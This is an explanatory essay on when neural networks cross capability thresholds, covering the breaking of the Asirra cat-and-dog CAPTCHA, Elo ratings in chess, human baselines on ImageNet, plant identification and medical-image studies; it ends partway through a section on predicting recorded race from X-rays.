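# When neural networks learn new distinctions or overtake human experts: the evidence on capability thresholds

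## What a capability threshold is, and how gradual improvement can look sudden

A capability threshold is a level of performance on a task that people treat as a dividing line, such as the score of a random guesser or a human expert. Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, have crossed many of these lines since about 2012. They can tell apart things that earlier programs confused, and they outscore professionals at some games and some kinds of image reading. A crossing tends to look sudden from outside, but the ability behind it may have developed gradually. Anyone who wants to forecast the next crossing has to work out whether it did.

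### Asirra and the twelve photographs

Asirra was a security test that depended entirely on one such line. It showed a website's visitor twelve photographs of cats and dogs and asked which were cats. Websites use tests like this, called CAPTCHAs, to keep out automated visitors, because they are easy for people and hard for programs. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) reported that people passed 99.6% of the time, in under half a minute. It estimated that a computer would have at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing unless machine vision improved greatly.

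They had some grounds for this. In an informal poll, experts in computer vision had said that a program would struggle to get more than 60% of such photographs right without a major advance, according to a contest page that Hugging Face, a host for datasets, reproduces. Guessing at random gives a 1 in 4,096 chance of sorting all twelve correctly, and 60% accuracy raises that only to 1 in 459. (The designers' 1 in 54,000 is lower than the chance for pure guessing, so it presumably counts extra protections on top of the photographs.)

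That limit lasted about five months, until Philippe Golle of the Palo Alto Research Center released a program in March 2008 that classified 82.7% of the photographs correctly. *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) reported that the program could pass the twelve-photograph test 10.3% of the time. It classified the images from measurements of their colour and texture, using support-vector machines rather than a neural network. Support-vector machines are an older method that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples.

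In September 2013 Kaggle, which runs machine-learning contests, invited anyone to do better at telling cats from dogs. After sixteen days, the leading entry had 96.7% accuracy and the next had 85.7%. Lopez (2013), in *Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs*, noted that the gap was wide enough to raise questions about the leader's methods. Pierre Sermanet eventually won with OverFeat, a neural-network library he had written during his PhD. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014) put his accuracy at 98.9%, and Mehri (2015), in *On Binary Classification with Single-Layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives 98.914%, citing Kaggle's leaderboard.

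| Source of the answers | Accuracy on one photograph | Chance of getting all twelve right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.02% |
| The level experts doubted | 60% | 0.2% |
| Golle's classifier, 2008 | 82.7% | 10% |
| Second-placed entry, 11 October 2013 | 85.7% | 16% |
| Leading entry, 11 October 2013 | 96.7% | 67% |
| Kaggle winner, 2014 | 98.9% | 88% |

Each figure in the last column is the accuracy raised to the twelfth power. This is correct if errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one photograph does not make a mistake on the next more likely. Errors are close to independent when the photographs are drawn at random from a large pool, but they would not be for twelve pictures from one badly lit animal shelter. Golle's figure of 10.3% matches this calculation to within rounding.

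As accuracy per photograph rose about 23 points, from 60% to 82.7%, the pass rate for whole tests rose by 10 points. The next 16 points of accuracy raised the pass rate by about 77 points. Someone who tracked only the pass rate would have seen almost no progress for years before the program suddenly worked. Accuracy per photograph shows the early improvement more clearly because it is a continuous measure, meaning that it reflects partial progress.

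Arithmetic does not explain all of the suddenness here. Golle's 82.7% was still the best accuracy on record when the contest opened, and the leading entry beat it by 14 points in little more than two weeks. The two results are five years apart, so we can't tell whether yearly contests would have shown a gradual rise or a jump. The method had changed, but switching to neural networks was not enough on its own to produce the gain. Mehri trained deliberately shallow networks on the contest's photographs, and the best reached about 81%, slightly below Golle's result.

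Programs did not have to match people to make Asirra less useful. A bot that passes one test in ten has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Lopez considered 82.7% accuracy enough to make Asirra obsolete. Golle took a milder view. He warned against using Asirra without safeguards and recommended dropping a scheme that gave partial credit, but he thought the token bucket algorithm, another of the designers' schemes, left a reasonable balance between security and convenience. The threshold that mattered to a website owner was therefore well below human performance, and its exact level depended on how many attempts the site allowed.

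### What the programs do, and what people compare them with

Golle's program and Sermanet's were both classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Classifiers need discrimination, which in this field means using data to tell categories apart.

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It runs examples with known answers through the network, measures how far the outputs are from those answers, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Golle had to decide in advance to measure colour and texture, whereas a network with many layers learns during training which features of the image to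 use.

A program can learn to play a game without human-provided answers through self-play. It plays against itself or its earlier versions, and training adjusts the program based on the result of each game. AlphaGo, which beat professional players of the board game Go, learned partly this way.

Accuracy is a good enough score for telling cats from dogs. Contests with many categories often use top-5 error instead, which is the share of images whose correct label is not among the classifier's five guesses. The best-known example is ImageNet, a photograph collection whose contest had 1,000 categories. Random guessing gives a top-5 error of 99.5% there but an error of 50% on cats and dogs, so percentages from different tasks are hard to compare.

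A human baseline is the score that particular people achieved on a task under stated conditions, which matter as much as the score. For example, if the 99.6% for Asirra is the pass rate for a single attempt, people did much better than the Kaggle winner, which passed 88% of the time. If people could take a second test after failing the first, the program should also get a second test for the comparison to be fair, and it would then pass about 98% of the time.

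Human baselines also differ greatly between tests that look alike. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) reported human accuracies of about 81% on reCAPTCHA and between 71% and 81% on hCaptcha, two later image tests. Bots in earlier research had reached 85% on reCAPTCHA and 98% on hCaptcha. The comparison is rough, since the bot figures come from other experiments and the human figures include participants who did not finish the study. Still, the 82.7% accuracy of Golle's program would be far below that of people on one picture test and roughly level with it on another.

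A human baseline is one point in the human range, which is the whole span of scores on a task, from a beginner's to that of the best person alive. A program can take a long time to cross that range. It is "superhuman" if it scores above the best human baseline in the conditions tested, though it may still make mistakes that no person would.

AI companies also use "capability threshold" in a narrower sense, to mean the level of a dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks, at which they must apply stronger safeguards.

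### Ratings and matches

Head-to-head contests can produce the same illusion as the twelve photographs. Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number that goes up when a player does better than expected and down when the player does worse. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains.

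The choice of 400 is a historical accident, which lecture notes from the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) trace to the US Chess Federation's existing use of 200 points as the width of one player class. Arpad Elo scaled his formula so that a 200-point lead would give an expected score of about 75% (the formula gives 75.97%). The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), still describes the scale as arbitrary, with a class interval of 200 points. According to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, the federation works from printed tables, which the formula closely approximates.

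Suppose a program improves steadily from 200 points below a champion to 200 points above, and the two play best-of-five matches without draws. The program's expected score in a game is then its probability *p* of winning that game. It wins the match if it gets its third win in the third, fourth or fifth game, so its probability of winning the match is *p*³ + 3*p*³(1−*p*) + 6*p*³(1−*p*)².

| Program's rating relative to the champion | Expected score per game | Chance of winning the match |
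|---|---|---|
| 200 below | 24% | 9% |
| 100 below | 36% | 25% |
| Level | 50% | 50% |
| 100 above | 64% | 75% |
| 200 above | 76% | 91% |

If the program gains 50 points a year, the 400-point climb takes eight years, and no single year stands out. But the public sees matches, and the program eventually wins one. Historians then record that date as the moment the machine overtook the champion. Longer matches make the change look even more sudden. In a race to eleven wins, the same climb raises the program's chance of victory from about 0.5% to about 99.5%, even though its rate of improvement stays constant.

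The table also shows that winning a single short match does not establish that a program is stronger than the champion, since a program 100 points weaker still wins one match in four.

In chess, for example, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of technological progress, treats the match as the point at which chess programs became superhuman. But the group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* notes that Deep Blue's win does not imply a higher rating than Kasparov's, and that the best machine rating passed the best human rating only in 2006.

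The later date, 2006, relies on ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. Thousands of games are better evidence of strength than six. But the Elo formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every program on the list would not change the predictions for games between them. Comparing the list with human ratings therefore requires games between programs and people to fix the offset, and the 2006 date is best treated as approximate.

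This problem does not affect the shape of the curve, since a constant offset cannot create or hide a jump. AI Impacts searched the Swedish ratings for discontinuities, meaning advances well above the past trend, and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found none worth ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, so the most famous threshold in computer games was crossed during fairly steady progress. The largest jump it noted, in 2008, was worth four years and came partly from new hardware.

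### Three events that people confuse

"The machine suddenly learned to do it" can describe three different things, and each calls for its own evidence.

An ability can appear while a single network is training. Researchers track this by testing the network at intervals on examples it did not train on, and plotting the score against the number of training steps. A sharp rise on such a plot may take minutes or days. It gives no information about progress in the field, because anyone who repeats the training should see much the same rise, whatever the year.

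Researchers call an ability emergent when a larger model has it, smaller ones lack it, and extrapolation from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The evidence comes from models of different sizes, trained in the same way and tested on the same task. The training condition is demanding, because a network can appear to lack an ability when it only needs a better training procedure. One of Mehri's networks got 48% of the cat and dog photographs wrong, close to chance. Another of the same size and design got 23% wrong after Mehri had trained its image filters on unlabelled patches and then held them fixed. Scoring can also mislead, since a pass mark that requires twelve correct answers in a row would make a smooth improvement with size look like a sudden new ability.

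The best result on a task can also pass a human score. Showing when this happened requires a series of best results over time and a human baseline measured under comparable conditions. Successive records are usually set by different systems, built by different people. The 16-point gap between Golle's classifier and Sermanet's winning entry, for example, is a difference between two systems, so it doesn't show how either one improved with training.

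None of these events implies another. Every network in a field might learn some distinction abruptly during training while the best published score rises by only a point a year. A record can also jump without any network learning abruptly, because someone has applied an existing method to a neglected task. The cat and dog contest looks partly like this, since its winner, Sermanet, had already won an ImageNet competition, as KDnuggets noted.

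## Trained people against image classifiers

Claims that computers see better than people often go back to ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2014 its organisers measured a human baseline, which was a single person's score, and another team reported beating it early in 2015. Later researchers tested more people and trained them better, and found that the best networks had taken several more years to pass them.

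### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues built a web page to measure the human baseline for *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The page showed one test photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with related categories grouped together and thirteen example photographs of each. The annotator could scroll or search the list, and picked five categories per photograph because the contest ranked programs by top-5 error.

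Untrained people found this extremely hard. Most often they failed to consider the right category because they didn't know it was on the list. The organisers therefore relied on two trained annotators. A1 practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, while A2 practised on 100 and labelled 258. They averaged about one photograph a minute, although identifying a breed of dog or a species of monkey could take several minutes.

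They were compared with GoogLeNet, the neural network that won the 2014 contest. A1 had a top-5 error of 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same 1,500 photographs. A2 had an error of 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet on the smaller sample, and about half of A2's errors came from overlooking the right category. The gap between the two people was about seven points, roughly four times the gap between A1 and GoogLeNet.

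A1's lead over GoogLeNet was probably real. Russakovsky and colleagues give a p-value of 0.022, meaning that if the two had the same underlying error rate, chance would produce a lead this large about 2% of the time. Their test treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of photographs. A paired test, which uses only the photographs where one was right and the other wrong, gives slightly stronger evidence. A1 was right on 72 of these and GoogLeNet on 46. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this favourable to A1 would occur about 1% of the time.

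The person and the network made quite different mistakes:

| Cause of error | A1 (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Confused fine-grained categories | 28 | 7 |
| Overlooked a category on the list | 18 | does not arise |
| Several objects in the photograph | 12 | 24 |
| Object small or thin | 0 | 22 |
| Colour or contrast filter | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

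Fine-grained categories, which differ only in small details, caused 37% of A1's errors and 7% of GoogLeNet's. ImageNet has about 120 breeds of dog, and few people can name them all. Small or thin objects caused 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and none of A1's. The network missed an ant on a stem and sunglasses on a standing person. People can use context to identify such objects, for example by inferring that a few feathers near someone's hand probably belong to a quill.

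If A1 had known animals well enough to avoid all 28 fine-grained errors, the human baseline error rate would have been 3.2% instead of 5.1%. The baseline depends heavily on how many kinds of dogs, birds, snakes and monkeys one annotator could recognise.

### The 2015 claim to have surpassed people

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, February 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet's 100,000 test photographs and described it as the first published result to surpass people in this contest.

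The margin over A1 was 0.16 percentage points, or about two photographs in A1's sample of 1,500. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* photographs is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), or about 0.57 points for A1, so a 95% interval for A1's error rate runs from roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. That range includes both the new result and the 5.98% that Baidu, the Chinese internet company, had reported shortly before. The sample is therefore too small to show whether either system was better than A1.

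That interval accounts only for the chance selection of A1's photographs, and not for differences between people, which nobody can estimate from one person. If the organisers had used A2's 12.0% as the baseline, all the leading entries of 2014 would have counted as superhuman, including one from He's own team with 8.06%.

The numbers were also uneven, since the 4.94% came from combining six networks. The best single network had an error of 5.71% on ImageNet's validation photographs, a separate set with published answers. People's answers can also be combined. A1 and A2 both labelled 204 photographs, and at least one of them was right on all but five, a joint error of 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet.

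I would not rely on the 2.4% figure. It counts the pair as correct whenever either person was right, which assumes someone could always tell which one to believe, and it effectively allows them ten guesses. Five errors are also too few to estimate an error rate precisely. But A1 and A2 did tend to fail on different photographs, so a team of annotators could plausibly do better than its best member.

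He and colleagues cautioned that their result does not mean machine vision beats human vision in general. Their system made no errors in 113 categories, but it missed 49% of letter openers and 38% of spotlights.

The networks' error rates also showed no dramatic jump as they passed the human level. GoogLeNet won the 2014 contest with an error of 6.66%, Baidu followed with 5.98%, and the next result was 4.94%. The human error rate lies between the last two results, which are about 1.0 points apart, compared with about 0.7 for the step before.

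### Five labellers and a new answer key

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the comparison with five people and a different scoring method. Top-5 error can be too generous. For example, a program that recognises only "turtle" can list all five of ImageNet's kinds of turtle and be marked right. Allowing one guess and one official label is too strict, because many photographs contain objects from several ImageNet categories. One photograph shows a groom, a bow tie and a gown, but its official label is the picket fence in the background.

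Three of the researchers therefore reviewed all 182,597 distinct first guesses that 72 existing models had made on 40,683 photographs and marked each as right or wrong. About 18% of the original ImageNet photographs had more than one right answer. The resulting measure, multi-label accuracy, is the share of photographs for which a person's or model's single guess matches any valid label.

The five labellers, who also co-wrote the study, trained much harder than A1 had. They practised on dogs, insects, monkeys and other difficult groups with immediate feedback, and wrote a guide to 431 of the categories. A dog-show judge with 20 years' experience helped settle hard cases among the 118 breeds. During the test, the labellers could consult 100 example photographs per category, compared with 13 for A1. Each labelled 2,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set whose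 collectors had closely followed the original procedure.

| Multi-label accuracy | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard older network | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% |
| Best network in the study | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% |
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% |
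| Labeller E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% |

All five people were 3 to 9 points better than the networks of early 2015, so the claim made that year fails even against the weakest labeller, at least under this scoring. By 2020 the best network was ahead of labellers A and B and just behind D. Labeller E still led it by 1.8 points, a difference fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.037).

On ImageNetV2, the best network scored lower than all five people. The people's scores hardly changed between the two sets, while every network lost 5 to 8 points. A network can therefore exceed a human baseline on one set of photographs and fall below it on another that people find no harder.

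One concern is that the researchers were grading their own work. Labellers A, B and C had seen the test photographs while building the answer key, though they then avoided them for six months. D and E had never seen the photographs, and both beat the best network on both sets. In the final review, the labellers could not look up their own answers, and the answers they judged included some from the networks.

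The people and the models again made different errors. All five people missed the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27, and 19 of those showed objects, such as a cup and a nail.

### Mistakes that were not mistakes

By 2022 the best networks were making so few errors that researchers could inspect every one. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues did this in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) for ViT-3B, a network with three billion adjustable weights. ViT-3B had made 676 apparent mistakes on the 20,000 ImageNet photographs that the new answer key covered. A panel of five reviewers decided that 298 of the 676 (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the network was right, the photograph was ambiguous, or the official label was wrong.

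There were so many false errors because Shankar's team had checked only the labels that earlier models or their own labellers had proposed. If a newer network gave a valid answer that was not among them, the key counted it as wrong. ViT-3B gave 221 answers that had not been proposed before, and the panel judged 140 of them correct. The other 158 false errors were found in a second look at the remaining photographs, where earlier reviewers had sometimes missed an object or applied a definition inconsistently.

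The paper's title refers to one of these cases, a photograph officially labelled "dough" that a network classified as a bagel. In another, a network classified a plain yellow car as a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of that city's taxis, and found the same car model and style of number plate.

ImageNet's labels are also inconsistent. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation photographs that also appear in the training set under a different label. For those they could check, about two-thirds of the training labels were also valid.

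Correcting the answer key raised ViT-3B's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%, although the network had not changed. An outdated key can therefore lower high scores on a test, and correcting it can look like an improvement in the network.

That left 378 real mistakes. The panel judged about 40% of them to be "major", meaning that anyone who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. For example, ViT-3B labelled a tray of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Most of the 378 were confusions between similar things, but in about 14% the network seems to have relied on misleading cues, often the surroundings. It labelled an image of a mouse, a monitor and a desk as "desktop computer" when no computer was in view.

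The training photographs suggest how this happens. In one case ViT-3B wrongly answered "dishwasher", and eight of the ten training photographs it represented most similarly to the test image showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher visible. A network trained on such pictures can presumably come to treat dishes as enough for the label, whereas a person knows that the word refers to the machine.

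Vasudevan and colleagues also compared two networks with labeller E on the 1,000 ImageNet photographs that E had labelled, using the corrected key for everyone:

| Multi-label accuracy | All | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Soups, 2022 | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| ViT-3B, 2022 | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Labeller E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

Greedy Soups, a model built by averaging the weights of several networks, correctly classified twelve more photographs per thousand than E. ViT-3B was ahead of E by only four per thousand, too few to tell them apart. On objects, E led Greedy Soups by about one photograph, so the two were level. Greedy Soups' overall lead came entirely from photographs of animals and other organisms.

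On ImageNet, networks went from below all five trained labellers in 2015, to the middle of the group in 2020, to slightly above the best in 2022. That looks much more like a gradual rise through the human range than a sudden overtaking. The labellers' weakest subject now decides who does better, and on that subject the natural comparison is with a specialist.

### Botanists

*Plant identification: Man vs. Machine* used part of the test from a 2014 plant identification contest to compare 27 sets of answers from programs with 16 from volunteers. The volunteers ranged from leading experts on the local flora to complete novices. The best botanists still did far better than the programs.

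By 2017 programs in the same series of contests had reached up to 90% accuracy across 10,000 species, according to *lifeclef 2018 expert*, AIcrowd's page on the following year's contest. That rematch, described in *Plant Identification: Experts vs. Machines in the Era of Deep Learning* (Bonnet and colleagues, 2018), tested nine neural-network systems from three research teams against nine expert botanists of the French flora. The paper concluded that the systems were now "close to the most advanced human expertise". This suggests that the best botanists were still slightly ahead, but that a large gap had mostly closed in four years.

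*Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018* explains that botanists had identified the test plants in the field. This made the answer key better than ImageNet's in one respect, because the right answer did not depend on what someone could make out in a photograph. But some photographs might not have shown enough to identify the species. A photograph may leave out the flower or fruit that distinguishes a species, and it cannot show whether the stem contains latex, so even a perfect botanist could score below 100%.

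For practical reasons, however, the experts labelled only a small subset of the test photographs, according to *Plant Recognition by Inception Networks*, a paper by one of the competing teams. The photo format favoured the programs, since a botanist would normally pick up the plant and turn it over. I think the result is good evidence that networks had come close to specialists at naming plants from photographs, but weak evidence about the exact ranking.

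### General models and fine-grained categories

All the programs described so far were also specialists, trained to choose from a fixed list. Many people now instead use vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. In recent tests, many of these models were surprisingly poor at distinguishing fine-grained categories.

In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked the vision-language model InternVL3 multiple-choice questions about photographs of birds. It was right 99.8% of the time when it only had to tell birds from other classes of animal, such as insects, 90.8% on questions about the genus, and 61.2% when the options were species within one genus. On yes-or-no questions about species, it scored 62.5%, where random guessing would score 50%.

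They also compared general models with specialised networks on five sets of photographs, and the specialised networks did better on all five. The gap was widest for types of aircraft. After further training on the task, general models that answered in words got 66.2%, against 95.4% for a specialised network. A simple classifier that used only the general models' internal visual features got 78.9%, so those features contained some information that was missing from the models' answers.

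The same pattern is stronger for aircraft seen from above. LLaVA, another general model, answered 60.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while a simple classifier using its visual features reached 94.8%. The features held much of the information needed to tell the aircraft apart, but LLaVA often failed to name them correctly. Yu and colleagues found that further training on specialised data improved the answers substantially. Someone who saw only the answers might mistake this improvement for a new ability.

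Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, tested 18 models on ten groups of organisms. Average accuracy fell from 72.5% for the phylum, one of the broadest divisions of life, to 12.3% for the full scientific name. The best general model named 26.9% of species correctly, while BioCLIP-2, a specialised network, named 54.4%. The comparison somewhat favours BioCLIP-2, because it was trained on the collection that supplied the test photographs and could choose from a fixed list of names.

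The form of the question affected accuracy even more than the choice of model did. When asked for an organism's common name, the 18 models were right 3.9% of the time on average, which on its own would suggest that they knew almost nothing. When given four options for the same photographs, they were right 64.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Rayeed and colleagues tested no people, so we can't tell from either set of scores whether these models perform in the human range. They also tested only models whose weights anyone can download, without step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest commercial systems may do considerably better.

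### Where people still see better

People keep a clearer lead on tasks that need no specialist knowledge. In January 2026, *BabyVision* tested models on visual tasks that young children can do, such as spotting differences, following a line and recognising simple patterns. Adults scored 94.1% and the best model scored 49.7%. In a pilot study, the strongest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was about 20% behind six-year-olds. *KidVis* (2026) found a smaller gap on similar tasks, where people scored 95.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 67.3. Several generations of models have appeared since then, so the gap may now be much narrower.

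Rayeed and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the stronger models they tested, counted groups of two to ten everyday objects exactly 94.9% of the time, but groups of two to ten animals 41.7% of the time.

These results depend partly on the choice of tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which also found consistent weaknesses in models, was designed to include only tasks that ordinary people can reliably solve, which guarantees a high human baseline. ImageNet's many dog breeds lowered the human baseline, because they filled more than a tenth of the test with distinctions that most people never learn.

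## Medical images: matching specialists and finding signals they do not see

Doctors who specialise in reading medical images are a stronger human baseline than ImageNet's labellers, and in 2016 and 2017 neural networks matched them on a few narrow diagnoses. Researchers then found that similar networks could detect information in medical images that doctors did not know was there, such as a patient's sex in a photograph of the retina. These tasks had no human score to measure a network's progress against, so researchers discovered the abilities only by testing for them.

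### How a reader study works

In a reader study, researchers show the same images to a program and several doctors, then compare each answer with a reference diagnosis. That diagnosis might come from a biopsy, what later happened to the patient, or a panel of doctors.

Every reader gets a score for sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it calls diseased, and one for specificity, the share of healthy cases it calls healthy. Neither score means much alone, since a reader that calls every image diseased has 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

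For each image, a network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and its users choose the cut-off above which they count the image as diseased. A lower cut-off catches more disease but causes more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (100% minus the specificity) at every cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. A doctor's decisions give only one sensitivity and one specificity, so each doctor is a single point on the same chart. If that point lies below the curve, some cut-off gives the network higher sensitivity than the doctor at the same specificity.

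The area under the curve, or AUC, sums up this trade-off in one number. It equals the probability that the network gives a higher output to a randomly chosen diseased image than to a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A clinic cannot work out from the AUC alone how many diseased patients it will miss or how many healthy ones it will wrongly flag, because those numbers also depend on the cut-off and on how common the disease is.

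### Matching eye and skin specialists

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a network on 128,175 photographs to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. A group of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded each photograph three to seven times. The network had to pick out "referable" cases, those serious enough to send to a specialist. It had an AUC of 0.991 on photographs from American screening sites and 0.990 on those from three French hospitals.

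The American test set had 683 referable photographs among 8,788. Gulshan's team had chosen two cut-offs beforehand, with these results:

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Referable cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90.3% | 98.1% | 66 | 150 |
| Sensitive | 97.5% | 93.4% | 17 | about 535 |

The sensitive setting catches 49 more cases than the strict one but raises about 385 more false alarms, which a screening programme might well accept. The strict setting roughly matches the specificity of the ophthalmologists who graded the training photographs, and the results of the ophthalmologists in the test lay close to the network's curve. An earlier program had reached similar sensitivity on the French photographs with a specificity of only 59.4%, though it was measured against a different reference diagnosis.

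The study's weakness is its reference diagnosis, which was the majority vote of the same ophthalmologists whose scores appear on the chart. All eight agreed on only 19.6% of the referable American photographs. Each ophthalmologist's vote helped set the correct answers, which raised their own scores. If the majority missed a subtle sign, a network that caught it was marked wrong, much as newer networks were marked wrong because of ImageNet's outdated labels. The study could therefore show that the network matched this panel, but could not show that it surpassed the panel.

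Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, avoided this problem by testing on skin lesions diagnosed by biopsy. They trained a network on 129,450 images of 2,032 diseases, then compared it with 21 dermatologists at telling the most common skin cancers from harmless growths and melanomas from ordinary moles. The network's AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, and most of the dermatologists' points fell below its curve. But like the botanists, the dermatologists had only pictures, and could not feel the lesion or ask how long it had been there.

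When Gulshan's team retrained their network on samples of 208 to 103,698 photographs, its performance improved with sample size up to around 60,000 photographs, then levelled off.

### A patient's sex from the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) used Gulshan's network design and training procedure, but trained networks to predict facts about the patient instead of eye disease. The training data were 1.78 million photographs of 284,335 people. For sex, the AUC was 0.97 both among 12,026 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, and among 999 patients from EyePACS, an American screening service.

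The accuracy of other predictions varied widely. In UK Biobank, the networks' age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age for everyone. For smoking, the AUC was 0.71. For body-mass index, the average error was 3.29, only slightly better than the 3.62 from guessing the average. A retinal photograph apparently holds a lot of information about some traits and very little about others, and nobody could have known which before trying.

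This differs from overtaking an expert. When programs compete with experts, people know the experts' level and can watch the programs approach it. Here there were no earlier scores to extrapolate from. The photographs dated from 2015 or earlier, and the network design was the one Gulshan's team had already used to find retinopathy. That team could presumably have found the signal for sex too, had it trained a network to look for it. The date of the discovery is therefore weak evidence of when networks became able to find the signal, because it depended on when someone first looked.

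The ability is surprising, but it seems to grow with the amount of training data rather than appear all at once. Later researchers trained networks for the same task on fewer photographs and got lower scores. Korot and colleagues used 175,825 UK Biobank photographs and reached an AUC of 0.93, according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. A Canadian team that trained on roughly 3,300 photographs got 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. The networks and test sets also differed, so these figures do not form a proper learning curve.

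### Teaching ophthalmologists what the network found

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), the Canadian team of Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues investigated whether people could also learn to tell male eyes from female eyes. They first trained their own network on photographs of healthy eyes. As a check, they trained a second copy with the male and female labels shuffled, and it did no better than chance.

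They then used two methods to get ideas about what the working network relied on. One highlighted the parts of a photograph that contributed most to the network's answer, which were mainly the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The other altered a photograph step by step to make the network more confident that the eye was male or female. The "male" alterations added thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels.

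Such pictures are easy to over-interpret, so the team used them only to form 14 specific guesses, which they tested on photographs the network had never seen. Nine of the 14 held up on 100 photographs, and five of those nine held up again on another 400, after a correction for testing several guesses at once. According to those five, male eyes had a greater total length of visible vessels, more branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in the upper quarter of the retina on the side nearest the temple, and a darker area around the optic disc.

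Next, 26 ophthalmologists tried to pick the male eye in each of 100 pairs of retinal photographs. They were right 51.6% of the time, while 31 people with no experience of such photographs were right 52.0% of the time. Neither result differed reliably from guessing. Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Accuracy during practice was already about 74%. On a second test without feedback, the ophthalmologists did much better, improving by 2.63 standard deviations.

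Scores on a pairs test can also be compared directly with the networks' AUCs, because a program's AUC is the share of random pairs it would be expected to get right by picking the photograph with the higher output. The ophthalmologists' first score therefore corresponds to an AUC of about 0.52. Their accuracy during practice was similar to the small Canadian network's AUC of 0.73 and far below the 0.97 that Poplin's team reported, though the photographs were different.

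Other researchers have tried to describe the difference using measurements that ophthalmologists already use. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier study that combined features such as the paths of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it, and reached an AUC of 0.779 for young adults. Delavari and colleagues point out that the earlier study tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for chance findings, so some of its findings may be spurious. Even if all of them are real, the named features leave much of the best network's performance unexplained. The network may also have relied on something other than the five differences people learned, since a real difference between two groups of eyes need not be one that the network uses.

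*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that networks can also predict sex in patients with retinopathy, about as well as, or better than, earlier networks trained on small collections of images. The paper suggests that the disease may look different in men and women.

### Recorded race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found another distinction that doctors had not expected. They trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The researchers treat race as a social category and warn against confusing it with genetic ancestry. The AUCs were 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the hospital system that supplied the training images, and 0.91 to 0.98 when a network trained on one of three large collections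 was tested on X-rays from another. Networks that distinguished only between Black and White patients reached 0.96 on chest CT scans, 0.91 on X-rays of the neck and 0.81 on mammograms.

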